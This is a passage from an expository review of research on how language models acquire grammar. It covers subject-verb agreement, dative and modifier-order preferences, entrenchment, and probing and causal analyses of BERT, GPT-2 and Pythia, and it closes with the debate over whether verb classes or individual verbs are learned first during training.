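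A model that scored the five versions at random would pass 20% of items. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent, but all four use the score of the correct phrase. The 47% is still well above 20%. Models that only count sequences of two or four words passed no items. Models trained on examples of a scrambled version of the phrase ("five beautiful a days") passed only 37% of the matching test. The real construction seems to have been easier to infer from the rest of English than the scrambled one was to learn from examples.

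To find out where the models' knowledge of the missing phrases came from, Misra and Mahowald also removed related patterns. Models gave the missing phrases lower scores when the training text also lacked expressions that treat a quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "six months is a long time". Removing a much larger random set of sentences lowered the scores less. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars", which look more like the missing phrases, had almost no effect.

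Part of the knowledge came from a simpler pattern. In the training text, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numerals do, which alone favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days". Scores also fell substantially when the researchers made adjectives and numerals equally common in that position. Some of what looks like generalisation from one construction to another may therefore be knowledge of which class of word usually follows "a", which is still a generalisation over word classes but a much shallower one.

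In the last experiment, the models trained on only half of the 2,448 phrases, either those with the most repetitive words or those with the most varied ones. Models trained on the varied half gave higher scores to new phrases, except when only the numerals varied. So repetitive examples helped models less in extending a pattern to new words, both in 100 million words of real text and in the artificial language.

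### Preferences without direct examples

Grammar also includes preferences between two correct forms. English speakers can say "I gave the dog a bone" or "I gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) trained models on 88 million words of text in which they had changed these sentences, called datives, in several ways. They measured how strongly a model's preference for "gave the dog a bone" depended on the length of the recipient ("the dog") relative to the thing given ("a bone"). A negative correlation means the model prefers to put the shorter phrase first.

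| Training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.43 |
| Every dative in both orders | −0.33 |
| No datives | −0.24 |
| No datives or similar verb phrases with two arguments | −0.22 |
| Every dative in the opposite order | 0.03 |

More than half of the correlation remained when the training text contained no datives. Reversing all 66,822 datives only cancelled the preference, so something in the other sentences must have supported it. Yao and colleagues suspected the general English tendency to put short phrases before long ones, so they reordered the phrases in every sentence of the text without datives. When short phrases came first, the models preferred short-first datives. When the order was random, they had almost no preference. When long phrases came first and each phrase also ended with its main word, as in some other languages, the preference reversed. This is unusually good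 evidence about the source of a generalisation, because the researchers changed the suspected source and the preference changed with it.

Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, studied the order of numerals, adjectives and demonstratives (such as "these") before a noun. English allows "two fluffy dogs" but not "fluffy two dogs". In 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, they replaced the 148,367 sentences in which a noun had more than one of these modifiers with versions that had only one, such as "two dogs" or "fluffy dogs". They trained models with 52, 110 and 350 million parameters on the resulting text and tested them on 150 pairs of orders. From smallest to largest, the models preferred the normal order in 76.0%, 73.3% and 70.0% of pairs.

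How often a modifier and a noun occur together seems to explain little about where the models place the modifier. Adjectives are more closely tied to particular nouns than numerals are, and numerals more than demonstratives, so putting the most closely tied modifier nearest the noun would produce the normal English order. But when Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld used the strength of these ties to predict the models' choices item by item, the predictions were right only 52% to 54% of the time.

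However, the filter did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases like "the two dogs" could stay in the text. A model that treats "these" like "the" could learn from those phrases that "these" comes first. This would help explain why the smaller models got 94% of items like "these two dogs" right, but not why they did much worse on items like "these fluffy dogs", the combination on which people usually show the strongest preference.

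### When absence is itself evidence

In all of these experiments, a model succeeds by generalizing to the missing combination. But a learner may also take a combination's absence as evidence that it is wrong. English speakers accept "the meeting lasted one hour" but reject "one hour was lasted by the meeting", though nobody taught them that "last" has no passive. One theory, called entrenchment, is that they heard the verb often but never in the passive, and inferred that the passive was wrong.

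In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) trained networks with GPT-2's architecture on 100 million words of web text. They measured how much worse each verb scored in the passive than in the active and compared these differences with people's ratings. The correlation was about 0.9 across 28 verbs, versus 0.68 for a model based on counts of three-word sequences.

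They then changed the training text so that ordinary verbs had the same ratio of active to passive sentences as verbs that resist the passive, such as "last". In the original text, "drop" occurs in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences. They cut these to 3,253 and 18 to match the ratio for "last". They did this for 12 combinations of an ordinary verb and a verb that resists the passive, and trained five networks on each. The ordinary verb's passive became less acceptable to the networks every time, but it became as unacceptable as the other verb's passive in only one case. Something besides this ratio evidently also led the networks to accept "was dropped by".

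In another experiment, Leong and Linzen added an invented verb to the training text up to 2,000 times, only in active sentences. The more often the verb appeared, the lower the networks scored its passive. They also varied the verb's meaning, because linguists have proposed that verbs take the passive more easily when the action changes its object, as with "rob" but not "border". The networks scored the passive slightly lower when the invented verb had appeared in sentences where the action changes its object. This effect was barely significant ($p = 0.049$) and is the opposite of the prediction, although the paper's general discussion reports it as support.

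Entrenchment makes experiments that withhold material from training harder to interpret. A low score for a withheld construction may mean that the model failed to generalise, or that it reasonably treated the construction's absence as evidence that it is unacceptable. Agreement tests with withheld pairs largely avoid this ambiguity. In Hobbs and McCoy's language, a withheld noun occurs with neither form of the verb, so the gap in the training data does not favour either form.

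### Evidence that filters leave behind

Removing a construction from real text is difficult because the programs that search for it miss cases. Yao and colleagues checked 4,000 sentences that their filter had passed and found one dative. They estimated from this that about 2,250 remained among 9 million sentences, and added the same number in the opposite order to cancel them out. They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but one case in 4,000 is also compatible with more than 10,000 missed datives. Misra and Mahowald tested how much a model could learn from a few hundred leftovers by replacing 300 of the phrases they had found with scrambled ones, and the results hardly changed.

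Even a perfect filter leaves indirect evidence in the training text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to identify this evidence in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* using influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence pushes a model towards particular answers. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the direct examples and removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text. Models retrained without these sentences lost more accuracy than models retrained without a similar random set, for every pattern and all five starting points. The median extra loss was 12 percentage points.

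Of the 15 patterns, agreement across a distracting noun had the highest share of direct examples, at 34% of its 60,000 most influential sentences. The removed sentences often shared part of the target's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped with reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so some of their indirect evidence may be direct evidence that the filter missed.

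Models cannot always generalise to patterns filtered from their training data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, far more than the other filtering studies used. It removed four patterns, including the link between words like "anymore" and negation. With 1.3 billion tokens or more, the filtered models' accuracy fell to chance or below on three of the four. On "anymore" and similar words, the model trained on the full 5.6 billion tokens got 86% right and the filtered one 54%. In *Finding Structure in Language Models*, by contrast, filtering had little effect on models' grammatical choices.

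The choice of patterns probably explains part of the difference, since Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately picked ones that depend on a few specific words or on rare sentence types. Model size may matter too, because a small model that has barely learned a pattern can't lose much accuracy on it. Some of the variation may also be chance, since Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model per condition.

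Oba and colleagues also got a negative result when they added invented words to the training text. Their models learned from direct examples, such as an invented name followed by "loves herself", but not when other words separated the name from the verb, as in the name followed by "helping the child loves herself". Linking a name to a verb across other words is close to what agreement across a distracting phrase requires.

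Researchers could not filter subject-verb agreement itself out of English, because nearly every present-tense sentence about a person or thing contains an example. The artificial-language experiment avoids this problem, but it uses only 40 nouns, one sentence pattern with optional phrases, and a network thousands of times smaller than the models people use. None of these studies ran the intermediate experiment of choosing nouns and verbs of matched frequency in natural text, deleting every sentence that contains both members of a chosen pair, and testing the retrained model on those pairs with and without attractors.

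## Evidence from inside the network

Changing the training text shows which examples a model needs, but not what goes wrong inside the model when it makes a particular mistake. Suppose BERT rates "the dog run" as more likely than "the dog runs". It may have wrongly learned that "run" is singular and applied the agreement rule correctly, or it may have learned that "run" is plural and failed to apply the rule. To tell these apart, researchers look at the network's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes for each word at each layer. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as singular or plural from those numbers.

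If a model behaves like the symbolic learner with noisy observations, its agreement errors should be no more common than its mistakes about grammatical number. Researchers can test this with a probe.

### Two probes on BERT

Wei and colleagues trained two probes on the copies of BERT for which they had controlled how often 60 verbs appeared in the training data. The subject probe predicted whether a nonce sentence needed a singular or plural verb, using BERT's final internal state at the position where the verb was hidden. The subject was the only clue, so a correct prediction means that BERT had identified the subject and encoded its number. They tested the probe on nouns and sentence frames that were not in the probe's training set.

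For the verb probe, they hid the noun instead and read the verb's number from BERT's state for the verb. They trained this probe on 331 other verbs and tested it on the 60, so it could not have memorised which of the tested forms were singular. It also could not use the "-s" ending, because BERT received each verb form as a single unit. A high score therefore means that BERT represents number in much the same way for different verbs.

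When Wei and colleagues varied the absolute frequency of the verbs, the verb probe made fewer errors on verbs that BERT had seen more often. The subject probe's error rate stayed flat, as it should, because the nouns had not changed. The combined error of the two probes came close to BERT's agreement error, as the noisy-learner account predicts. A learner that always applies the rule goes wrong when it has mistaken exactly one of the two words, since two mistakes cancel out. If it misjudges the subject with probability $e_s$ and the verb with probability $e_v$, and the mistakes are independent, its agreement error is

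$$e_s(1-e_v) + e_v(1-e_s)$$

With hypothetical error rates of 15% for the subject and 5% for the verb, the formula gives an agreement error of 18.5%. It also fits both ends of BERT's learning curve. If the learner guesses the verb's number at random, the agreement error is 50% however well it knows the subject, and BERT's error was 50.1% after one training sentence per verb form. If the learner always knows the verb's number, only mistakes about the subject remain, which would explain why BERT still got about one nonce sentence in seven wrong after 10,000 examples.

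Two things weaken this result. Wei and colleagues compare overall error rates, so the probes and BERT may have failed on different sentences. The subject probe also reads the same state that BERT uses to predict the verb. If BERT represented the subject's number but failed to pass it on to the blank, a failure to apply the rule would look like a mistake about the subject.

The verb probe identified the target form's number about equally well however common the competing form was, so the probes did not explain the effect of relative frequency. BERT was therefore predicting the more common form even though its internal states contained the information needed to predict the right one.

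### How a common verb form can outvote the rule

In logarithms, the earlier Bayes' rule equation for the odds of two verb forms becomes a sum of the evidence from the sentence and the frequency ratio:

$$\log\frac{P(v^{+}\mid c)}{P(v^{-}\mid c)} = \log\frac{P(c\mid v^{+})}{P(c\mid v^{-})} + \log\frac{P(v^{+})}{P(v^{-})}$$

Take a sentence in which "combats" is correct, and suppose that the singular subject favours "combats" by 20 to 1. That figure is invented, but "combat" really is 102 times as common in the training text. The log-odds of the correct form are then

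$$\log 20 - \log 102 \approx 3.0 - 4.6 = -1.6$$

If "combat" and "combats" were equally common, the model would prefer the correct form by 20 to 1 after either a singular or a plural subject. But frequency favours "combat" by about 100 to 1. After a singular subject, the model prefers the incorrect "combat" by about 5 to 1. After a plural subject, it prefers "combat" by about 2,000 to 1, because the evidence and the frequency both favour that form. A model can therefore have the number of both the subject and the verb right and still choose the wrong verb form.

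BERT's actual errors fit this account less neatly. With evidence of 20 to 1, it should narrowly prefer "fishes", whose competing form is 18 times as common, but it got 88% of those sentences wrong. It also got "combats" right in about a fifth of sentences, which on this account requires evidence stronger than 102 to 1. The strength of the evidence must vary a good deal between verbs and sentences, and the word counts also include uses as nouns.

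Frequency could not override a categorical rule in this way. If a singular subject ruled out "combat" altogether, the evidence for "combats" would be infinite, and no frequency ratio could outweigh it. So either BERT has a rule of finite weight, or it has no rule and only tendencies that usually favour the right form. Wei and colleagues leave this question open.

A rule of finite weight can still belong to a symbolic system. In the lecture slides *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, Pavlick, who was also an author of the BERT study, argues that symbolic systems may be probabilistic and that prior expectations in such systems often outweigh the evidence. Pavlick gives the example of Bayesian networks, which connect symbols by probabilities.

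The argument is easiest to see with a learner that is unsure of the subject. Suppose it follows the agreement rule without exception, so that singular subjects never take "combat" and plural subjects never take "combats". If it can't be certain whether the subject is singular, it has to weigh both possibilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{combats}\mid c)}{P(\text{combat}\mid c)} = \frac{P(\text{singular}\mid c)}{P(\text{plural}\mid c)} \times \frac{P(\text{combats}\mid \text{singular})}{P(\text{combat}\mid \text{plural})}$$

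Suppose a network gives a 95% probability that the subject is singular, and "combat" is 102 times as common after plural subjects as "combats" is after singular ones. The network will favor "combat" by about 5 to 1, even though its agreement rule has no exceptions and it has classified both verb forms correctly. If the probability were 99.9%, it would favor "combats" by about 10 to 1.

A probe that outputs only "singular" or "plural" can't detect this difference, because it would be right in both cases. The effect of relative frequency therefore does not show that BERT lacks a rule, but it is evidence against the idea that BERT settles on singular or plural for the subject and then applies the rule as if that choice were certain.

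### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A more basic weakness of probes, described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), is that a probe is separate from the model it examines. Its success shows that a property correlates with the model's internal states, but not that the model uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats the point and adds that the information a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing. BERT's states mark "combats" as singular, but BERT may not use this information when it predicts a verb.

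*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the final-layer states for the parts of an image that contained objects, but replacing those states no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the states did change the answer, although probes could read little about the count there.

Researchers can answer the objection by changing the network's internal states and checking whether the predicted verb changes too. *Under the Hood* (2018) reports an early success with an LSTM, where using probes to alter the network's states strongly improved its predictions of the verb's number.

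### Swapping the number of the subject

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured how strongly the subject controls the verb in GPT-2 and two other models. They replaced a singular subject with its plural, or the reverse, and compared the model's preferences before and after. In effect, they calculated

$$\frac{P(v_{sg}\mid \text{singular subject})}{P(v_{pl}\mid \text{singular subject})} \times \frac{P(v_{pl}\mid \text{plural subject})}{P(v_{sg}\mid \text{plural subject})} - 1$$

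A bias towards the more common verb form cancels out, as it does in Yu and colleagues' noun scores. In the "combat" example, the two fractions are 20/102 and 20 × 102, so the result is 399, the same as for a verb whose forms are equally common. The measure reflects only the evidence from the subject, so a model can score well and still get "combats" wrong.

When the verb came straight after the subject, the average ratio was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of GPT-2. If the evidence were equally strong for singular and plural subjects, its strength would be roughly between 30 to 1 and 70 to 1 for each. Typical evidence is probably weaker, because a few extreme cases can dominate an average of ratios. The effect was smaller when a prepositional phrase or a relative clause came between the subject and the verb. The subject therefore had a large influence on GPT-2's choice of verb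 form, but a 100-to-1 difference in how common the two forms are could plausibly outweigh it.

Finlayson and colleagues then changed one neuron at a time, a neuron being a single unit of the network that outputs one number. They left the subject unchanged, set the neuron to the value it would have had with the other subject, and measured how much the model's choice of verb shifted. GPT-2 used one pattern of neurons when the subject and verb were adjacent and another when even a single adverb separated them. The most important neurons overlapped more between similar sentence structures than between dissimilar ones. This suggests that GPT-2 does not handle each phrase separately, but also does not use one mechanism for all agreement.

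They drew nouns and verbs at random to limit the influence of familiar phrases. But they did not check which combinations had occurred in training, so the results do not show whether the same neurons handle unseen pairs.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, got a much larger effect in BERT by changing many numbers at once. They trained a probe to separate singular from plural subjects, recorded the direction that the probe used, removed that direction from the states, and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave a set of up to eight directions $b_j$ that carry number. They then moved each internal state $h$ along those directions:

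$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the position of $h$ along direction $b_j$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 erases the number information, and setting it to 2 reverses it. If BERT uses these directions, its accuracy should fall to about 50% when the information is erased and towards zero when it is reversed.

BERT originally chose correctly between "is" and "are" in 91.7% of sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire ___ happy". After Hao and Linzen changed the states for every word at the eighth of BERT's twelve layers, it chose wrongly in 84.6%. They used an $\alpha$ of 5, which moves a state to the opposite side, four times as far out as it started. Smaller values gave the same pattern but weaker effects.

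The number information was also quite separate from other information. Changing it in words other than nouns and verbs did not affect how well BERT predicted those words. Changing eight random directions instead increased BERT's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, 52.8-fold on average.

When only the subject showed grammatical number, changing only BERT's state for the subject in the early layers brought accuracy close to zero. When another verb also showed the number, as in "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", the same change had no effect. BERT had evidently stored the number in other positions too.

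These results answer the objection to probes in the case of "is" and "are". But both forms are very common, and most ordinary nouns will have occurred with both of them in BERT's training text. The experiment therefore does not test unseen noun-verb pairs, or verbs like "combat" that have one form much more common than the other. Hao and Linzen note that familiar word combinations might influence the verb in more natural sentences.

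### Number features shared by many words

If a model has a singular category, the same internal feature should control agreement for many different nouns. The 2026 study *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to look for such features. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that translate a model's internal state into a short list of active features, chosen from thousands. The researchers first studied Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, then looked for the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.1-8b.

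Almost all the noun features that affected the verb marked plural nouns. Removing a plural feature from a plural subject shifted the models towards singular verbs, and adding it to a singular subject shifted them towards plural ones. The table shows the effect of the strongest such feature in each model on sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. A value of 100% would mean that the feature accounted for the whole difference between a singular and a plural subject.

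| Model | Removing the feature from plural subjects | Adding it to singular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 64% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 56% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 46% | 69% |

The researchers conclude that the models mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default. If so, a model that has not learned a rare noun's number will tend to treat the noun as singular, so its mistakes will fall mostly on rare plurals. Neither the noisy-learner account nor the item-specific account predicts this imbalance by itself.

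Pythia-70m had several plural features, each strongest on a different group of nouns. One was strongest on words for people, such as "women" and "children", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words to do with art, religion and learning. These features were broader than individual words but narrower than a single grammatical category. An exemplar model might produce something similar, because nouns with related meanings would support each other. The larger models each had one dominant plural feature and fewer minor ones, which looks more like a general category.

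The study's measure of agreement covers 367 verbs, but it gives less weight to verbs that the model is unlikely to use in a given sentence and leaves out forms that are often nouns. It therefore gives less weight to the cases in which frequency causes the most trouble. The study also does not separate seen pairs from unseen ones.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced subject-verb agreement through Pythia-1b, a larger model from the same family. They found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that copies information from one word's position to another's. Ten of the neurons respond to plural subjects. The head carries the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb there. Giving these parts the values they have for a subject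 of the opposite number moved the model's verb preference 83% of the way to its preference for that subject.

The ten subject neurons were active on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns and words that are not nouns. The researchers checked this on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns, so the neurons respond to plural nouns in general. This result also supports, by a different method, the finding that singular is the default.

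Most of what the head contributes passes through a single dimension, as one number. That number can encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and how clearly, but it has little room to encode whether the subject was "section" or "dog". This is good evidence that the network doesn't choose the verb form by looking up the particular subject-verb pair. But it covers only the main route, and the network could use another route to recall very common pairs.

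Yao and colleagues found the circuit using 16 nouns and six verb forms, then tested it on 13 new nouns and 36 new verbs. It worked about as well, moving the preference 82% of the way for the new nouns and 85% for the new verbs. But these words were new only in the sense that they weren't used to find the circuit, and they could have appeared together many times in Pythia's training text. That text is the Pile, which Hofmann and colleagues searched in their work on GPT-J, so it is feasible to count which test pairs it contains.

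The subject's influence on the verb form also varies between verbs. The model preferred the correct form by an average log-odds of 3.48, or about 32 to 1, on the original verbs, and 2.19, or about 9 to 1, on the new and mostly less common ones. These averages include both singular and plural subjects, so a bias towards one form should largely cancel. If the wrong form were 20 times as common as the correct one, that difference would outweigh a subject's influence of 9 to 1, even with the circuit working normally. Five of the eight neurons near the verb push towards the wrong form, and the model's preference for the right one grew by about a quarter when Yao and colleagues disabled all five.

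### Number features shared across languages

A mechanism that also works for other languages can't depend on particular English words. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*) looked for the attention heads that control subject-verb agreement in 29 languages, using models from five families. They gave a model a prompt with one subject, replaced the output of one head with its output for a different subject, and measured how much the model's choice of verb form changed. Languages in which verbs change with the subject tended to rely on the same heads. English resembled these languages more in the third person singular, where its verbs take an "-s", than in forms where the verb does not change.

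The prompts were short instructions such as "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense:", followed by a pronoun. They are closer to grammar exercises than to ordinary writing. Pronouns like "she" and "they" also occur with almost every verb, so the test contains few unseen pairs. Gidi and colleagues kept only items that the models got right, which leaves out the errors that would show when the mechanism fails. The shared heads are good evidence that the models reuse a mechanism across languages, but not that this mechanism overrides memory for particular words.

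In their picture experiments, Studdiford and Misra come closer to combining an internal change with unseen pairs. They changed only the new noun's embedding, and the model had never seen that noun with any known verb. If the model then chooses the right verb form, it must already have had a way to turn a singular embedding into a singular verb.

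## Which comes first in training, word classes or single words

Suppose a trained model treats "give" and "sell" alike, predicting a person or group after both "gave it to the" and "sold it to the". It may have learned a class of such verbs first and how each verb is used later, or it may have learned each verb separately and then formed the class from their similarities. The finished model could look the same either way, but researchers can follow the order of learning if the developer saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

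Linguists disagree about which comes first in children. On the abstraction-first account, children link what they hear to general categories from early on. The evidence is that young children can work out roughly what an unfamiliar verb means from sentence structure, and make errors like "you can't happy me", which extend a pattern to a word that doesn't allow it. On the exemplar-first account, children begin by storing what they hear. The evidence is that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence types they have heard it with, and learn even basic word order slowly.

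Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, used the two accounts to make predictions about a language model. If the model learns abstractions first, it should distinguish "give" and "sell" from "go" and "walk" before it distinguishes "give" from "sell". If it learns exemplars first, the order should be reversed.

### Verb classes in GPT-2

They used 450 checkpoints of a small GPT-2, covering 400,000 training steps. A step is one update of the network's weights. They chose four classes of verbs that differ in the kind of noun that follows a preposition:

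| Class | Examples | Number of verbs | Preposition | What the next noun names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dative | give, sell, grant | 35 | to | A recipient |
| Motion | go, walk, flee | 36 | to | A place |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet, talk | 16 | with | The other party |
| Spray-load | spray, load, smear | 16 | with | A substance |

Jian and Manning compared dative verbs with motion verbs, and reciprocal verbs with spray-load verbs, so the preposition could not give away the class. They took real sentences, cut them off just before the noun ("Toby accordingly goes to the"), and averaged GPT-2's next-word predictions over all the sentences for a verb. To compare the averaged predictions $P$ and $Q$ for two verbs, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

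$$D_{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left[P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}\right], \qquad M(x) = \frac{P(x)+Q(x)}{2}$$

The sum runs over every possible next word $x$, and $M$ is the average of the two predictions. The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ when no word is possible under both. If a coin toss chooses one of the two verbs and a word is then drawn from that verb's predictions, the divergence is the amount of information the word gives, on average, about which verb was chosen.

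An untrained network predicts much the same words after every verb, so the divergences between verbs' predictions all start near zero. Jian and Manning measured item learning as the average divergence between a verb and the others in its class. For class learning, they counted the verbs whose predictions were significantly closer to those of their own class than to those of the other class. They judged significance with the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the divergences.

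For dative and motion verbs, the classes began to separate 50 steps before the verbs within each class did. For reciprocal and spray-load verbs, both separations began at the same time. The separation between classes peaked at about step 3,000 for dative and motion verbs and step 1,000 for reciprocal and spray-load verbs, but verbs within a class kept moving apart until the end of training. Three training runs with different random starting points gave the same pattern.

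These classes were only slightly ahead of single words. The later steps that the paper names, such as 300, 950 and 1,900, are all multiples of 50, so the checkpoints at this stage may also have been 50 steps apart. If so, the classes led by a single checkpoint. The other two classes tied with single words, which is evidence against exemplar-first learning but not for abstraction-first learning.

The training text might have produced this order in any learner. To check, Jian and Manning built a memoriser from the same text. For each verb, it counted the words that followed within ten tokens in the relevant construction, leaving out words like "the". They added 0.5 to every count to avoid probabilities of zero. As the memoriser processed more text, the dative verbs first moved apart, because each had appeared with different words, and then came together again. Only then were the distances between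 classes larger than those within them. GPT-2 did not behave like this, so they concluded that it learns abstractions first.

A second experiment covered verbs that need an object ("astound"), verbs that don't ("fall"), and relative clauses such as "the person that they sold the land to". Class-level differences again appeared as soon as any differences did. But GPT-2 did not learn relative clauses for all verbs at once. The typical reciprocal verb showed the effect from step 950 and the typical dative verb from step 1,900. GPT-2 therefore learned something broader than a fact about one verb but narrower than a general rule for relative clauses.

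### Memorisers that separate the classes first

Houghton and Kapatsinski replied in August 2026 that this memoriser is only one of many, and that others learn in the same order as GPT-2. They simulated two that are designed only to memorise. Both have no word classes and base their predictions for each verb only on observations of that verb, so what they learn about "sell" cannot affect "give".

The simulated language has a vocabulary of 1,000 words and two classes of verbs, one of 35 and one of 36. Each verb has 50 preferred words. It shares some of these with all the other verbs and some with only the verbs in its class, and the rest are specific to it. Houghton and Kapatsinski varied these proportions and how strong and even the preferences were. This gave 108 settings, and they ran each one 50 times.

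Their Zero-Sensitivity Learner has no noise. It starts by giving every word the same probability, $1/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and moves in a straight line towards the verb's true probabilities $P_v$:

$$\hat{P}_v(x) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{V} + \alpha\,P_v(x)$$

Here $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. This learner separated the classes before the verbs within them in 85% of the runs. It followed the reverse order in 12% and separated neither in 3%. The exceptions came mostly from settings in which verbs of the same class shared few words specific to that class and had very uneven preferences.

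Their Variable-Sensitivity Learner draws actual words and counts them. After $n$ observations of a verb, its estimate is

$$\hat{P}_v(x) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(x) + k}{n + kV}$$

This is the smoothing that Jian and Manning used, with $k$ now free to vary. The value of $k$ sets how far a single observation can move the estimate. Suppose the first word the learner meets after "give" is "public". With $k = 0.001$, the estimate for "public" jumps from 0.001 to about 0.5. With $k = 1$, it rises from 0.001 to 0.002. The results, in per cent of runs, depended heavily on this setting:

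| $k$ | Classes first | Single verbs first | Tie | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 99.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 98.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 70.3 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 2.8 |

The same memoriser can therefore look exemplar-first or abstraction-first, depending on how strongly it reacts to each word.

Classes tend to separate before single verbs because of how the simulations test for the start of learning. Classes count as separated once 10% of the verbs pass the Mann–Whitney test. Verbs within a class count as separated once their average divergence stays above 0.01 for three checkpoints in a row. The class test only compares distances with each other, while the item test has an absolute threshold. If verbs of the same class are 0.002 apart early in training and verbs of different classes are 0.004 apart, the class test can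 already detect the difference, but the distances within a class must grow fivefold to reach the item test's threshold. A learner whose estimates move smoothly away from a uniform start will therefore tend to pass the class test first.

A very sensitive learner passes the item test almost at once, by accident. If it has seen "give" followed once by "public" and "sell" followed once by "museum", the divergence between the two verbs at $k = 0.001$ is about 0.34, far above the threshold, although one word is almost no evidence about either verb. At $k = 1$, the same observations give a divergence of about 0.0002, so the learner has time to collect enough words for the shared preferences of the class to show.

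Jian and Manning did not use these exact criteria for their verb classes. According to the reply, they read the starting points off their plots, and the threshold of 0.01 comes from their second experiment. The two measures are still asymmetric, because the class curve counts verbs that pass a ranking test, while the item curve is a raw average that has to rise visibly above zero. Houghton and Kapatsinski also tried 25 combinations of thresholds in two representative settings, one where classes came first and one where single words did, and the order never changed.

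The original memoriser, with a $k$ of 0.5, clearly learned single verbs first. In the simulation in the table, which gives every verb the same number of observations, the order at that value is a toss-up. When Houghton and Kapatsinski made some verbs much more common than others, as in real text, the order flipped at a $k$ of about 3 to 5 instead, which puts 0.5 on the side of single verbs first. The match is only rough, because the simulated vocabulary is about a fiftieth the size of GPT-2's.

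The reply's criticism of the method is convincing. If a learner known to have no word classes can pass a test for learning classes first, passing that test is not evidence of abstraction. Houghton and Kapatsinski acknowledge that they have not shown GPT-2 to be a memoriser. Their data are synthetic, with two classes where the original study had four, and they did not run their tests on GPT-2's own learning curves. They say the checkpoints are not public, but Jian and Manning describe them as free to download, so someone should be able to check whether they are available.

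Independent evidence also gives reason to doubt that any language model is a pure memoriser of this kind. Such a learner gives the same probability to every word it has not yet seen after a verb, whether or not the word is suitable, and it has no information about a new verb. It could not match BERT's success on unseen subject-verb pairs or on new words whose embeddings had never been trained.

Houghton and Kapatsinski suggest that GPT-2 might nevertheless behave like a learner with a high $k$ because it at first treats similar contexts alike and separates them only with more training, as Kapatsinski (2026) found in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*. This would reduce the effect of any single observation. But such a model uses what it learned in one context to make predictions in another, which Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulated memorisers cannot do. They don't regard this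 sharing as evidence of abstraction, since it may follow from storing everything in the same set of weights. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as abstraction, which the order of learning can't resolve.

Jian and Manning offer one more piece of evidence that the simulations do not cover. They tracked the probabilities of four nouns over training: "public" and "family", which are typical after dative verbs, and "airport" and "scene", which are typical after motion verbs. A noun's probability changed in similar ways across verbs of its usual class for longer than it did across verbs of different classes. The noiseless memoriser should also show similar changes across verbs early in training, because its estimate for each noun moves directly towards the true value, and the estimates for verbs with similar preferences move in the same direction. This evidence may therefore have the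 same weakness.

### Unseen combinations over the course of training

To test a 2026 proposal by Morris and colleagues that language models begin by memorising and generalise only when they run out of capacity, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, they tracked how the models handled familiar and unseen combinations. Testing models on withheld combinations does not require comparing two starting points.

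In one of the languages, there are 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word each from categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a word from category U either before or after them. The five core words can combine in 100,000 ways, of which the networks trained on 50,000. Wang and colleagues measured how many bits of information a network needs to encode a sentence, which is the negative logarithm (base 2) of the sentence's probability. A network that knows nothing needs $6\log_2 60 = 35.44$ bits. One that knows the grammar perfectly, but not which sentences were in its training data, needs

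$$1 + 6\log_2 10 = 20.93 \text{ bits}$$

The extra bit is for the position of the U word. A network can only get below 20.93 by remembering particular combinations.

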